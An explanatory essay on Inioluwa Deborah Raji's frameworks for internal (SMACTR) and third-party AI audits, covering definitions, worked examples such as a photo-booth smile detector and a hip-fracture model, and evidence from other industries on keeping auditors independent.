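# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's frameworks for internal and third-party AI audits and their limits

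## What counts as an AI audit and who carries it out

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named AI system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the findings. Auditing is routine in finance, health care and food safety, and researchers brought it to software fairly recently. Christian Sandvig and co-authors proposed the term "algorithm auditing" in 2014 for ways of detecting discrimination on online platforms (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*). New York City now requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes independent auditors as a key part of plans to control the most advanced models.

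Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how machine-learning systems behave in use and which legal and institutional arrangements would hold their owners accountable. From 2022 to 2025 she led a Mozilla Foundation team that worked on tools for auditors. Four papers contain most of her work on how audits should be run and why many change little. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out SMACTR, a five-stage procedure for audits by a company's own staff. Raji's eight co-authors all worked at Google. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed and interviewed people working in and around AI auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) draws lessons from audit schemes in other fields on how to give outsiders a real role in AI oversight. In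 *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed, Ojewale, Vecchione and Raji (2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others and examined which had led to change.

### The 2024 definition and what it leaves out

In the fullest definition, from Birhane and colleagues, an audit is any independent assessment that measures an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its stated or unstated goal. Some parts of this definition are less strict than they appear.

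An auditor counts as independent here if they are operationally distinct from the team that built the system, even if they draw a salary from the same company. Ojewale and colleagues, the same five authors in a different order, also treat in-house auditors as independent if they work outside the product and engineering teams. A bank's own model-risk department meets this low standard, as does a contractor who hopes for more work from the same client. The requirement keeps developers from calling their own debugging an audit, but it does little about conflicts of interest.

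An audit needs a concrete, specific target, ideally one connected to a system in use. Auditors often cannot access the product itself, so Birhane and colleagues accept stand-ins. One audit of Proctorio, which sells exam-monitoring software, examined OpenCV, the open-source code underneath the product. Auditors of training data often work on public datasets because most companies do not disclose their own. Findings from a stand-in are easier to dismiss, because the vendor can reply that the finished product behaves differently.

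Expectations can be as broad as a list of AI principles or as specific as a numerical threshold, such as the four-fifths rule. Under this US guideline, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Some auditors test for compliance with a law, while others state their own norm and argue for it.

Ojewale and colleagues use "accountability" in its legal and political sense: facing consequential judgement for a system's behaviour and impacts. An audit must therefore aim to inform some decision about the technology, though the aim can be implicit. Birhane and colleagues accept work that its authors never labelled as auditing, and cite Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. Identifying an implicit aim takes judgement, so two reviewers could probably classify the same paper differently.

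Suppose researchers train a loan-approval model on invented applicants and show that evening out its error rates between men and women reduces its accuracy somewhat. No lender uses the model. The study may be excellent, and lenders may learn from it, but it falls outside the definition because it has no specific target and nobody has to answer for the result. If the researchers ran the same calculations on a named bank's model and compared the results with the bank's duties under lending law, they would be auditing. Abstract work on fairness, performance or safety is also excluded when it has no link to anyone's accountability.

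Other writers use broader definitions. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards relating to an AI system. This definition doesn't mention independence or accountability, so a developer's own pre-launch tests could qualify. Diakopoulos also argues that audits only produce information, which other people must then understand and act on. This is compatible with the 2024 definition, under which the auditor must aim for accountability but the audit need not achieve it. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen counted two or three meanings of "audit" among the speakers at a single event, from on-chip verification of a model's characteristics to verification of corporate practices, and warned that arguments over key terms can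 stall policy work for months or years.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system, separately from the team that built it. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor to examine the system. In a third-party audit, a body that has no contract with the organisation examines the system.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues count the responsible-AI teams at large technology companies among first-party auditors. Their second parties include ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software. Their third parties include ProPublica, the news organisation that analysed a commercial score for predicting whether defendants would reoffend and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

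*Outsider Oversight* follows an older convention from other industries. In that convention, the second party is a customer, or someone the customer hires, who checks that a supplier has kept to a contract. A public agency that buys face-recognition software and has it tested for bias would be an example. A third party is an "ostensibly independent" body engaged specifically to do the audit, usually against standards fixed beforehand. The company under audit may be the one that engages it. Raji and colleagues cite the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market. Journalists and academics fall outside the scheme. Their oversight has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, Raji and colleagues write,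 but it is not conventionally called an audit.

Birhane and colleagues drop the numbering and call an auditor internal if it has some contractual relationship with the target, and external if it has none. Reporters and academics can therefore carry out audits as external auditors, while the "independent auditors" that the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire count as internal. Raji and colleagues had used "internal" more narrowly in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, to mean a dedicated team of the organisation's employees.

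In a hypothetical case, a software vendor pays a consultancy to examine its tool for sorting job applications and write a report. Meanwhile, a newspaper with no contract with the vendor submits made-up applications to the same tool and records the results.

| Paper | The consultancy paid by the vendor | The newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* | Outside the definition of an internal audit, since the auditors are not employees | External audit |
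| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Second-party audit | Third-party audit |
| Raji and colleagues, *Outsider Oversight* | Third-party audit by convention, but internal oversight because of the contract | External oversight, not conventionally an audit |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal audit | External audit |

The classification in *Outsider Oversight* is less firm than a table makes it look. Raji and colleagues concede that people disagree about how to classify hired consultants. Later, when discussing conflicts of interest in first- and second-party audits, they mention ORCAA's work for HireVue, although HireVue had hired ORCAA much as Facebook had hired Business for Social Responsibility. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an article on Raji's proposals for auditor access, again uses "third-party auditor" in the looser sense, which includes investigative journalists and academic researchers.

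The hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed study of its product as a "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that members of the research community objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The company had at least an argument for the label under the convention in *Outsider Oversight*, but none under a definition based on contracts. Even under that convention, having employees as co-authors is hard to reconcile with any notion of independence.

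Raji and colleagues respond to this confusion by advising readers to judge an audit by its arrangements rather than its label: who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the scope and access, and what has to happen afterwards. Where the audited company controls all of these, they write, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one. This is sound advice for anyone commissioning or judging an audit, since the label "third-party" does not even show who paid the auditor.

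A contract with the company gives an auditor more access in return for some independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that external audit "adds independence and loses access". An outsider can often send inputs to a system and record the outputs, but training data, intermediate models and records of who approved what usually stay inside the company. An auditor's position therefore partly determines which kinds of evidence the auditor can collect.

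### Process checks and outcome tests

A process check examines how people designed, documented and approved a system. An outcome test measures what the system does with test inputs or how it affects people once it is in use.

In the 2020 paper, Raji and colleagues present the internal audit as a way to check that engineering processes meet declared ethical expectations, such as a company's published AI principles. Auditors also test the finished system, but they first go through a checklist of the documents that developers should have produced, which Raji and colleagues call a "procedural evaluation". Birhane and colleagues found that regulators' audits also tend to be procedural rather than substantive. In a 2023 review, Mökander describes process-oriented audits that look at a provider's governance structures and quality management. He wants auditors to combine this work with studies of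 how systems affect users and societies over time.

A system can pass an audit of its developer's process and fail an audit of its results. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that screens applications for warehouse jobs. The vendor's files contain a description of the training data, a statement of intended use, the minutes of an ethics review and a signature on every form. Company policy also promises that the tool will wrongly reject qualified men and qualified women at rates within five percentage points of each other. An auditor who checks the process finds nothing missing. Another auditor tests the tool on 1,000 applications from qualified men and 1,000 from qualified women, and it rejects 100 of the men and 250 of the women. The error rates are 10 and 25 per cent, so the gap is three times what the policy allows. The paperwork may still be truthful, since the forms may not have required that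 comparison. Conversely, a firm with no records could fail the first audit even though its tool has equal error rates.

Those figures describe how the tool behaves on test inputs, so its effects on people have to be measured separately. Recruiters may overrule the tool or read only the first twenty names on its list, and real applicants may differ from the ones in the test. Raji and colleagues warn in the 2020 paper that real-world data can drift from training and test data, and that people use systems in ways their designers never intended. They point to criminal justice and web journalism, where researchers have found large gaps between intended and actual use.

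A test can also measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for additional care. It predicted future health-care costs well. But less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. According to the researchers who examined the algorithm in 2019, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for support from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have passed the system. The researchers found the inequality by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

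In their questionnaire, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors separately about accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, about real-world outcomes, and about the corporate environment and engineering process. These distinctions are also useful when reading an audit report, because a word like "performance" may refer only to results on test data.

### The four stages of an audit

Measurement is only part of an audit. Birhane and colleagues describe four stages, based on a seven-stage scheme that Ojewale and colleagues developed from 390 audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners. Not every audit includes all the stages.

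The work starts with discovering harms. The auditor decides which organisation to examine and identifies who might be harmed and how. Leads come from affected people or from the auditor's own investigation. For the warehouse tool, the lead might be several complaints from experienced women who never got an interview.

The auditor then identifies the standards that the system should meet, and this choice can decide the verdict. In the invented test, the tool accepted 90 per cent of the qualified men and 75 per cent of the qualified women. Dividing 75 by 90 gives about 0.83, so the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule but breaks the vendor's five-point promise. A consultant hired to apply only the four-fifths rule would report a pass.

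The third stage, analysing performance, is the evaluation itself. Its methods include statistics, interviews and document review, so it covers both process checks and outcome tests. The evaluation depends heavily on what data and model access the auditor can get. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from the 2024 paper that an audit needs to state the problem and the goal as well as describe its methods. An auditor who begins at the third stage has not stated the problem or the goal.

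Auditors can work before release, during a cycle of redesign and limited release, or after wide adoption. Those with a contract can often begin before release, while outsiders usually have to wait until the product is in use.

The last step is communicating the results, which for Birhane and colleagues includes advocacy for change. The audience may be the audited company, a regulator, the public, or a legal or engineering team inside the organisation. In the job-application tool example, the newspaper can publish its findings as it likes, but the consultancy gives its report to the vendor, which decides who else reads it unless the contract or a law provides otherwise.

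## How to run an internal audit with SMACTR

Outside auditors usually arrive after release and see little beyond a product's outputs, so Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR for a company's own auditors, who can look for harm before launch with direct access to the system and the people who built it. The auditors' findings can lead the company to change a product or drop it. The work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and Raji and her co-authors think the slowness is useful in high-stakes fields. An audit differs from ordinary quality assurance because software can pass its engineering tests while violating the company's ethical commitments, just as a power plant can run reliably and still pollute.

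Much of the procedure comes from older industries. Aerospace engineers use checklists, trace requirements through to the finished design, and carry out failure modes and effects analyses (FMEAs), in which they list the ways a product could fail and rank them by priority. US law requires medical device makers to follow documented design controls, and they keep a design history file as evidence that they did. In finance, internal auditors get free access to staff and records. AI teams tend to work faster and write less down, so an auditor should expect gaps in the files.

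| Stage | What the product and engineering teams provide | What the auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; a statement of the principles that apply | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Design records; interviews | Stakeholder map; interview findings; first FMEA |
| Artifact Collection | Model cards; datasheets | Checklist of required documents |
| Testing | Access to the system | Results of adversarial tests; risk chart |
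| Reflection | A mitigation plan, written with the auditors | Updated risk analysis; summary report |

Raji and her co-authors illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI for clients. Its principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Its auditors examine projects for two clients: a photo-booth camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and a child-abuse screening tool similar to several real ones.

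### Scoping

The auditors start by finding out what the product is for and which principles it has to meet. They read the requirements and look at how similar products have turned out elsewhere, but hardly touch the system itself at this stage.

The social impact assessment describes how the system could change people's lives, including their health, property and communities, and how severe the harm could be in the setting where it will be used. The assessment informs an ethical review, in which reviewers ask who is likely to be affected and whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want an internal ethics board to conduct the review with independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. One technique is to ask reviewers, after a preliminary verdict, whether they might come to regret it.

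Company X expects the photo booth to cause nothing worse than inconvenience and some excluded or dissatisfied customers, but a poor screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family. If the auditors misjudge the stakes at this point, they will probably test for the wrong things later. Risk assessments also tend to miss harms nobody has thought of, so the auditors should add open-ended "what if" questions.

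### Mapping and the FMEA

Next the auditors work out who built the system, who decided what, and whose cooperation they need. They record each person's role in a stakeholder map so that others know whom to ask later. They also review records of earlier versions and draw a diagram of the system, which is especially useful where several models feed one product.

Interviews with engineers and product managers can uncover decisions that made sense separately but cause trouble together, such as one team's choice of dataset and another's choice of model. Auditors should also ask what the team's metrics leave out. These interviews depend on staff talking frankly, so the Mapping stage includes winning their support.

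The FMEA begins here too. The auditors gather known problems from the literature, technical documents and interviews, then list each foreseeable failure with its effects and rank them. They use the ranking to decide what to test first and revise it as results come in. The smile detector could fail people with autism, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait, so the testers need pictures of such people rather than a random set of smiling faces. With the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the tests have to measure both kinds of error.

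Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted SMACTR for health care and used numerical scores to rank failures. Their "risk priority number" combines scores for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how easily staff could detect it before it does harm. In their example, auditors score severity and frequency from 1 to 4. If they multiply the two scores, as engineers often do, a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most once in six months gets 4 × 1 = 4, and so does a minor failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Few hospitals would find the two equally acceptable, so Liu and colleagues warn against reading the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it, though it is useful for deciding which failures to examine first.

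### Artifact Collection

The auditors now check that the development team has produced the required documents. A model card describes how developers built a model, what they assumed, what the model is for, and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet records how a dataset's creators collected the data, whether it contains information about people, and whether anyone carried out an ethical review.

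These documents may be scattered across teams or missing. Auditors can sometimes make the team write them retrospectively, or write them themselves. Both options weaken the evidence, because a team that writes its records during an audit knows what the auditors hope to read, and auditors are poorly placed to judge a document they drafted. People can also fill in checklists without thinking about the risks, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

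The photo booth's model card warns against treating a detected smile as proof of a good mood. Its datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 face images, 77.8 per cent of which show people aged 45 or under. The 2020 paper by Raji and her co-authors gives the skin-tone figures the wrong way round, as 14.2 per cent lighter-skinned and 85.8 per cent darker-skinned. The source it cites, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), has 85.8 per cent lighter and 14.2 per cent darker. A team that used the reversed figures to balance its training data would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. An auditor who only confirmed that a datasheet existed would miss the mistake, so it helps to check a few important figures against the data or the original source.

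The 2020 paper has no equivalent documents for the screening tool. Its full set of worked templates covers only the photo booth.

### Testing

The auditors now try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked highest in the FMEA. In adversarial testing, they choose inputs they expect to cause errors. They may test combinations of characteristics such as age and skin tone, because a system can work acceptably for each of two groups overall but badly for people who belong to both.

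In the invented case, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which threatens Company X's fairness principle. For the screening tool, the auditors test a range of profiles to check whether the model has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. Both products also threaten the privacy principle, since one handles faces and the other children's data.

The auditors then rate each risk high, mid or low on a chart that combines likelihood with severity. They take severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial tests. But the failure rate in these tests can differ from the rate in ordinary use. If the testers show the camera 100 smiling faces that they expect it to struggle with, and it misses 30, it won't necessarily miss 30 per cent of customers. To estimate that rate,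 the testers would need a sample that resembles the people who use the booth.

### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles they confirmed during Scoping, update the FMEA and say which principles the product would put at risk. They work with the engineers to write a mitigation plan that lists which problems to fix and in what order. The design history file collects the documents from the whole process so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The summary report condenses that file for readers who need the findings in one place.

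Company X could approve the photo booth on certain conditions. Engineers would retrain the detector on more varied faces. The product would treat a smile as a pose rather than an emotion, and the smile trigger would stay off until the customer opted in. Customers would also see a notice about consent and image storage. Raji and colleagues do not list retesting among these conditions, but an auditor should probably add it. They point out elsewhere in the paper that changing one part of a machine-learning system can affect all the others. The old test results may therefore not hold for the retrained detector.

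The screening tool is a harder case. Company X may pause or cancel the project, but it first has to ask whether the use is ethical at all and whether its team could carry out the mitigation plan. The paper leaves the decision open.

### How much of the procedure is outcome testing

Scoping, Mapping and Artifact Collection consist almost entirely of process checks. The outcome tests come in the fourth stage, Testing, and use test inputs. Since the audit finishes before launch, it cannot measure what happens to people once the product is in use. Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial tests of launched products, but these would measure the system's behaviour rather than its effects on people.

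Raji and her coauthors write that metrics are necessary but "should not become aims and ends in themselves" when a company decides whether a system is acceptable. Choosing what to measure and which errors matter more requires value judgments.

Suppose the screening tool processes 10,000 reports, of which 100 concern children in danger. At one setting it misses 10 of those children and wrongly flags 1,980 other families, so it is right 80.1 per cent of the time. At a stricter setting it misses 30 children and wrongly flags 495 families, and its accuracy rises to about 94.8 per cent. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time, so accuracy is no guide here. Moving from the strict setting to the looser one finds 20 more children but wrongly flags 1,485 more families, or about 74 for each child. The company needs the tests to know this figure, and then has to decide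 whether finding the extra children justifies the extra wrong flags. The interviews and ethical review are meant to ensure that it makes this decision openly.

### A modified SMACTR audit of a hip-fracture model

The best-documented use of the procedure on a real system is in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which applied a modified version to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model was trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. On 400 further images from the same hospital, it detected 95.5 per cent of the fractures and correctly identified 99.5 per cent of the unbroken hips. None of the doctors compared with it did better on either measure.

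The researchers mapped the clinical task, carried out an FMEA and tested subgroups by age, sex and type of fracture, but found nothing that looked badly wrong. A radiologist then reviewed the model's ten errors. Three came from a group of six images of abnormal bones, some showing Paget's disease, which gave an error rate of 50 per cent for that group, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. The model had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find obvious. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner said that these risks "were only detected via audit".

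Six images are too few for a reliable error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the result as something to investigate further. But the subgroups chosen in advance had not revealed the problem, which appeared only when someone looked at the actual mistakes. Auditors who test only for the failures they foresaw in the FMEA could miss a similar problem.

The researchers also ran the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. With the same cut-off for reporting a fracture, it found only 75 per cent of the fractures, a result they considered clinically unusable. A much lower cut-off raised the figure to 97.4 per cent, but the share of unbroken hips that the model correctly cleared fell from 100 to 87.8 per cent. Nobody could have worked this out from the Adelaide paperwork, so a hospital that buys such a model has to test it on its own patients.

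The study has a weakness as an example of an internal audit, because the auditor, Oakden-Rayner, had helped to develop the model. The researchers also had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not check for differences between those groups.

Liu, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues leave open who should do such audits. They would like developers and hospital staff to work together, because developers can retrain a model, while hospitals can restrict its use, add human checks or withdraw it. They also report that the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist to audit their AI regularly. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, lists SMACTR and its medical version among existing frameworks. Their inclusion is evidence of interest in the method, but not of how many hospitals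 use it or whether it makes patients safer.

### What an internal audit leaves unsettled

In SMACTR, auditors measure a product against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, but defend them as a guide until more formal, universal standards exist. However, an audit is unlikely to fault a company on fairness if the company has no fairness principle. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, call it "debatable" whether the procedure can show if a system is really ethical. They also object that it covers only internal audits and one phase of a system's life. More generally, they argue that auditors who only check a system against its developers' definition of quality will not find the developers' blind spots. They suggest that developers write down why they think the system is good enough, so that auditors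 can challenge the argument and its assumptions. Auditors should also be free to devise their own tests, although this makes audits harder to compare.

SMACTR has no threshold for acceptable performance either. If a classifier works better for one group than another, engineers will want to know how small the gap has to be, but the 2020 paper says only that the field could develop such standards. Company X never has to quantify its fairness principle. Liu and colleagues offer a partial answer for medicine, where a hospital can agree on minimum performance levels in advance and stop using a device that falls below them, though someone still has to choose those levels.

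The procedure also starts after the company has decided what to audit, a choice that Raji and her co-authors call equally important but don't cover. A firm could follow every step for its photo booths and never examine its screening tool. Because both cases are invented, Company X's managers accept the auditors' advice without resistance. The paper offers no evidence of what happens when a deadline or a large contract is at stake.

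An internal audit also depends on colleagues' cooperation. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the recommendation code that the social network X has published and found 13 places where it depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released. They compare this inventory with what Mapping and Artifact Collection would yield if the auditors could not speak to engineers or see undisclosed settings. For example, the code lowers the ranking of posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow by multiplying their scores by 0.75, but X can override that value in the live product. An internal auditor could ask an engineer for the current value, but one whose colleagues won't answer is in much the same position as Bekavac and Mayer.

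Internal auditors also share an interest with the company they examine. Raji and colleagues admit that independence is hard to maintain and that an audit can become reputation management. They reply that internal audits are one part of a wider system of checks. Internal audits have helped control risk in aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, but companies in those industries also answer to regulators. The documents from an internal audit can also help outside auditors if the company releases them.

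Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's Google co-authors, had led the company's Ethical AI team together and later left in disputed circumstances. In December 2020, Gebru said Google had fired her after she challenged a demand to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said she had set several conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the paper had reached reviewers too late and ignored relevant research.

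Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

The two sides still describe these disputes differently, and neither dispute was about a SMACTR audit. But by both accounts, Google's managers had the final say over whether its researchers could publish the paper under the company's name. Internal auditors depend on their employer in the same way, and SMACTR gives them no independent body to turn to if management rejects their findings.

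## How to set up third-party audits that stay independent

Raji and colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one, because a company that controls its internal auditors can often control outside ones too. It can do so without interfering with their work, by hiring a firm that wants repeat business, leaving its most doubtful product out of the contract and keeping the report to itself.

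A good result on a narrow question can also distract from a larger problem. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed 100 per cent accuracy across all demographic groups under a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. That figure had no bearing on whether Clearview had obtained its face photographs lawfully, which was disputed in legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union.

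### Thirteen existing audit schemes

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, nearly all American, to see how other fields handle these problems. They classify ten as third-party audits, but in six of those the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Only the four run by regulators would meet the stricter definition, which rules out any contract with the audited company.

| Scheme | Who faces an audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor can examine |
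|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial statements | Every company under the rules | The company | Premises, accounts, governance |
| Children's products | Every product under the rules | The company | Samples, in a laboratory |
| California greenhouse-gas reports | Every emitter under the rules | The company | Premises, emissions data, staff |
| Aviation whistleblower reports | Organisations named in a complaint | The regulator | Documents |
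| Nursing homes | Every home in the public insurance programmes | The regulator | Premises, clinical records, staff and residents |

All 13 schemes give auditors access to some information that the public cannot see, whereas outsiders who examine AI systems often get no such access. In every scheme where a company hires its own third-party auditor, it must choose one that an official body has accredited. Buyers of AI audits mostly face no such limit.

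The comparison shows only which rules are common. To find out which ones work, Raji and her co-authors turned to studies of audits and inspections, which they grouped under five design choices.

### Choosing the target and the question

An audit scheme can cover every organisation in a field, or use complaints and risk assessments to choose which ones to audit. The second approach suits a field with few auditors, as long as the complaints are informative. David Stevenson found in 2006 that complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But Constantine Kontokosta and Boyeong Hong found in 2021 that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems such as bad roads to their city's hotline. AI adds a further difficulty, since a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved.

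Raji and colleagues recommend publicly disclosing which algorithmic products are in use and creating a national system for reporting AI incidents, with extra effort to hear from groups that seldom complain. Regulators could then pay outside auditors, through contracts or bounties, to examine systems that attract repeated complaints.

The auditor also needs a question they can answer with evidence. Nobody can audit an entire social network for "bias", so Raji and her co-authors suggest starting from existing law. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act's provisions on disparate treatment, which at least settles what kind of evidence counts. Vague instructions produce reports that nobody can compare. In 2012, Robert Eccles and co-authors examined climate disclosures from companies that all had the same guidance from the US securities regulator. Some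 companies had published detailed emissions figures, others had used boilerplate, and some had disclosed nothing.

### Keeping the auditor independent

The strongest evidence on keeping auditors independent comes from a two-year randomised trial in India by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Polluting firms normally paid their own auditors. In the trial, some auditors drew their pay from a common pool instead, and the researchers assigned them to firms at random and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors' reports were more accurate, but the trial supports the three changes together better than it supports the change in pay alone.

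Vehicle emissions testing also rewards lenient inspectors, because drivers tend to abandon stations that fail their cars. Lamar Pierce and Michael Toffel found in 2013 that private stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standards. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many observers think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. But in 2021, Anna Bedford and co-authors found that the chance to sell other services did not lower the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

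Familiarity can weaken an auditor's independence, as money can. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in global supply chains and found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The evidence for making auditors rotate is mixed. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge of a financial audit, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that a newcomer sometimes catches old mistakes. But a newcomer also has to learn the business, and an AI auditor might need months just to understand how data about housing advertisements move through a large platform.

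Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fees. They also want an oversight board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The proposed board could discipline auditors, forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether they must rotate. Financial auditing is only a partial model for this plan, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

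### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

An audit of HireVue's hiring software shows how a company can shape an audit without dictating its findings. HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the scope. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models, which makes it a small process check. HireVue announced the results through its own public-relations channels. Although the title of a 2021 HireVue announcement refers to the company's "Commitment to Transparent and Ethical Use of AI in Hiring", people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the audit report.

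Christo Wilson and co-authors, some of them pymetrics employees, called their work at pymetrics a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped to frame the questions. Raji and colleagues say that this compromised the auditors' independence, and that the contract restricted how widely they could share results. However, cooperation can get auditors inside a company that would otherwise shut them out. A reader may reasonably trust the answer to the agreed question, but should also ask which questions pymetrics would not have agreed to.

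### Giving the auditor access

Companies can also influence an audit by preparing for it. Veronica Toffolutti, Martin McKee and David Stuckler studied 205 National Health Service hospitals in England and found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. An AI company that knows when and how an auditor will test its product could similarly prepare for the test. Companies can filter the evidence too. In 2000, Dara O'Rourke found that PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits of factory working conditions had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

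Auditors with no contract face even greater obstacles. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society organisations that had scrutinised it. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

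Raji and her co-authors reject trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, because a company can let approved auditors use a system without revealing how it works internally. They call this mediated access and cite the face-recognition testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which accesses companies' models through a purpose-built software interface.

NIST's programme also shows that an auditor with access to models may still not test them for differences between demographic groups. NIST ran these tests for years before it measured such differences in 2019, after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of commercial face-analysis products. NIST found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

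### Setting professional standards

Two honest auditors can examine the same thing and disagree. In a 2017 study, Daniel Ho, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, found that food-safety inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. His randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Short, Toffel and Hugill likewise found that better-trained teams reported significantly more violations at suppliers. AI auditors are unlikely to agree more often than food inspectors about whether a system is "fair".

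More detailed rules can help. Financial auditors in Belgium made fewer errors after the country adopted more rule-based standards. But Pingyang Gao and Gaoqing Zhang warned in 2019 that very strict standards can encourage box-ticking and leave auditors less able to handle unusual cases.

The evidence for licensing, in which the state decides who may practise, is weak. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to the accountants' quality, and Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' teeth. Licensing also reduces the supply of practitioners, and AI auditing needs more of them. Raji and colleagues prefer training, common standards and accreditation by a professional body. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics,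 and withdraw it from anyone who, for example, sold a company's information to a competitor.

They say the research strongly supports all of this, but the studies they cite support training much more strongly than accreditation. For accreditation, the studies mostly show that other industries use it.

### Acting on the results

The last choice is what to do with the audit report. Raji and colleagues propose a registry that would hold every report and release summaries, either to the public or only to vetted people. Regulators could see more than the summaries. The registry would prevent companies from hiding bad results and let researchers compare audits.

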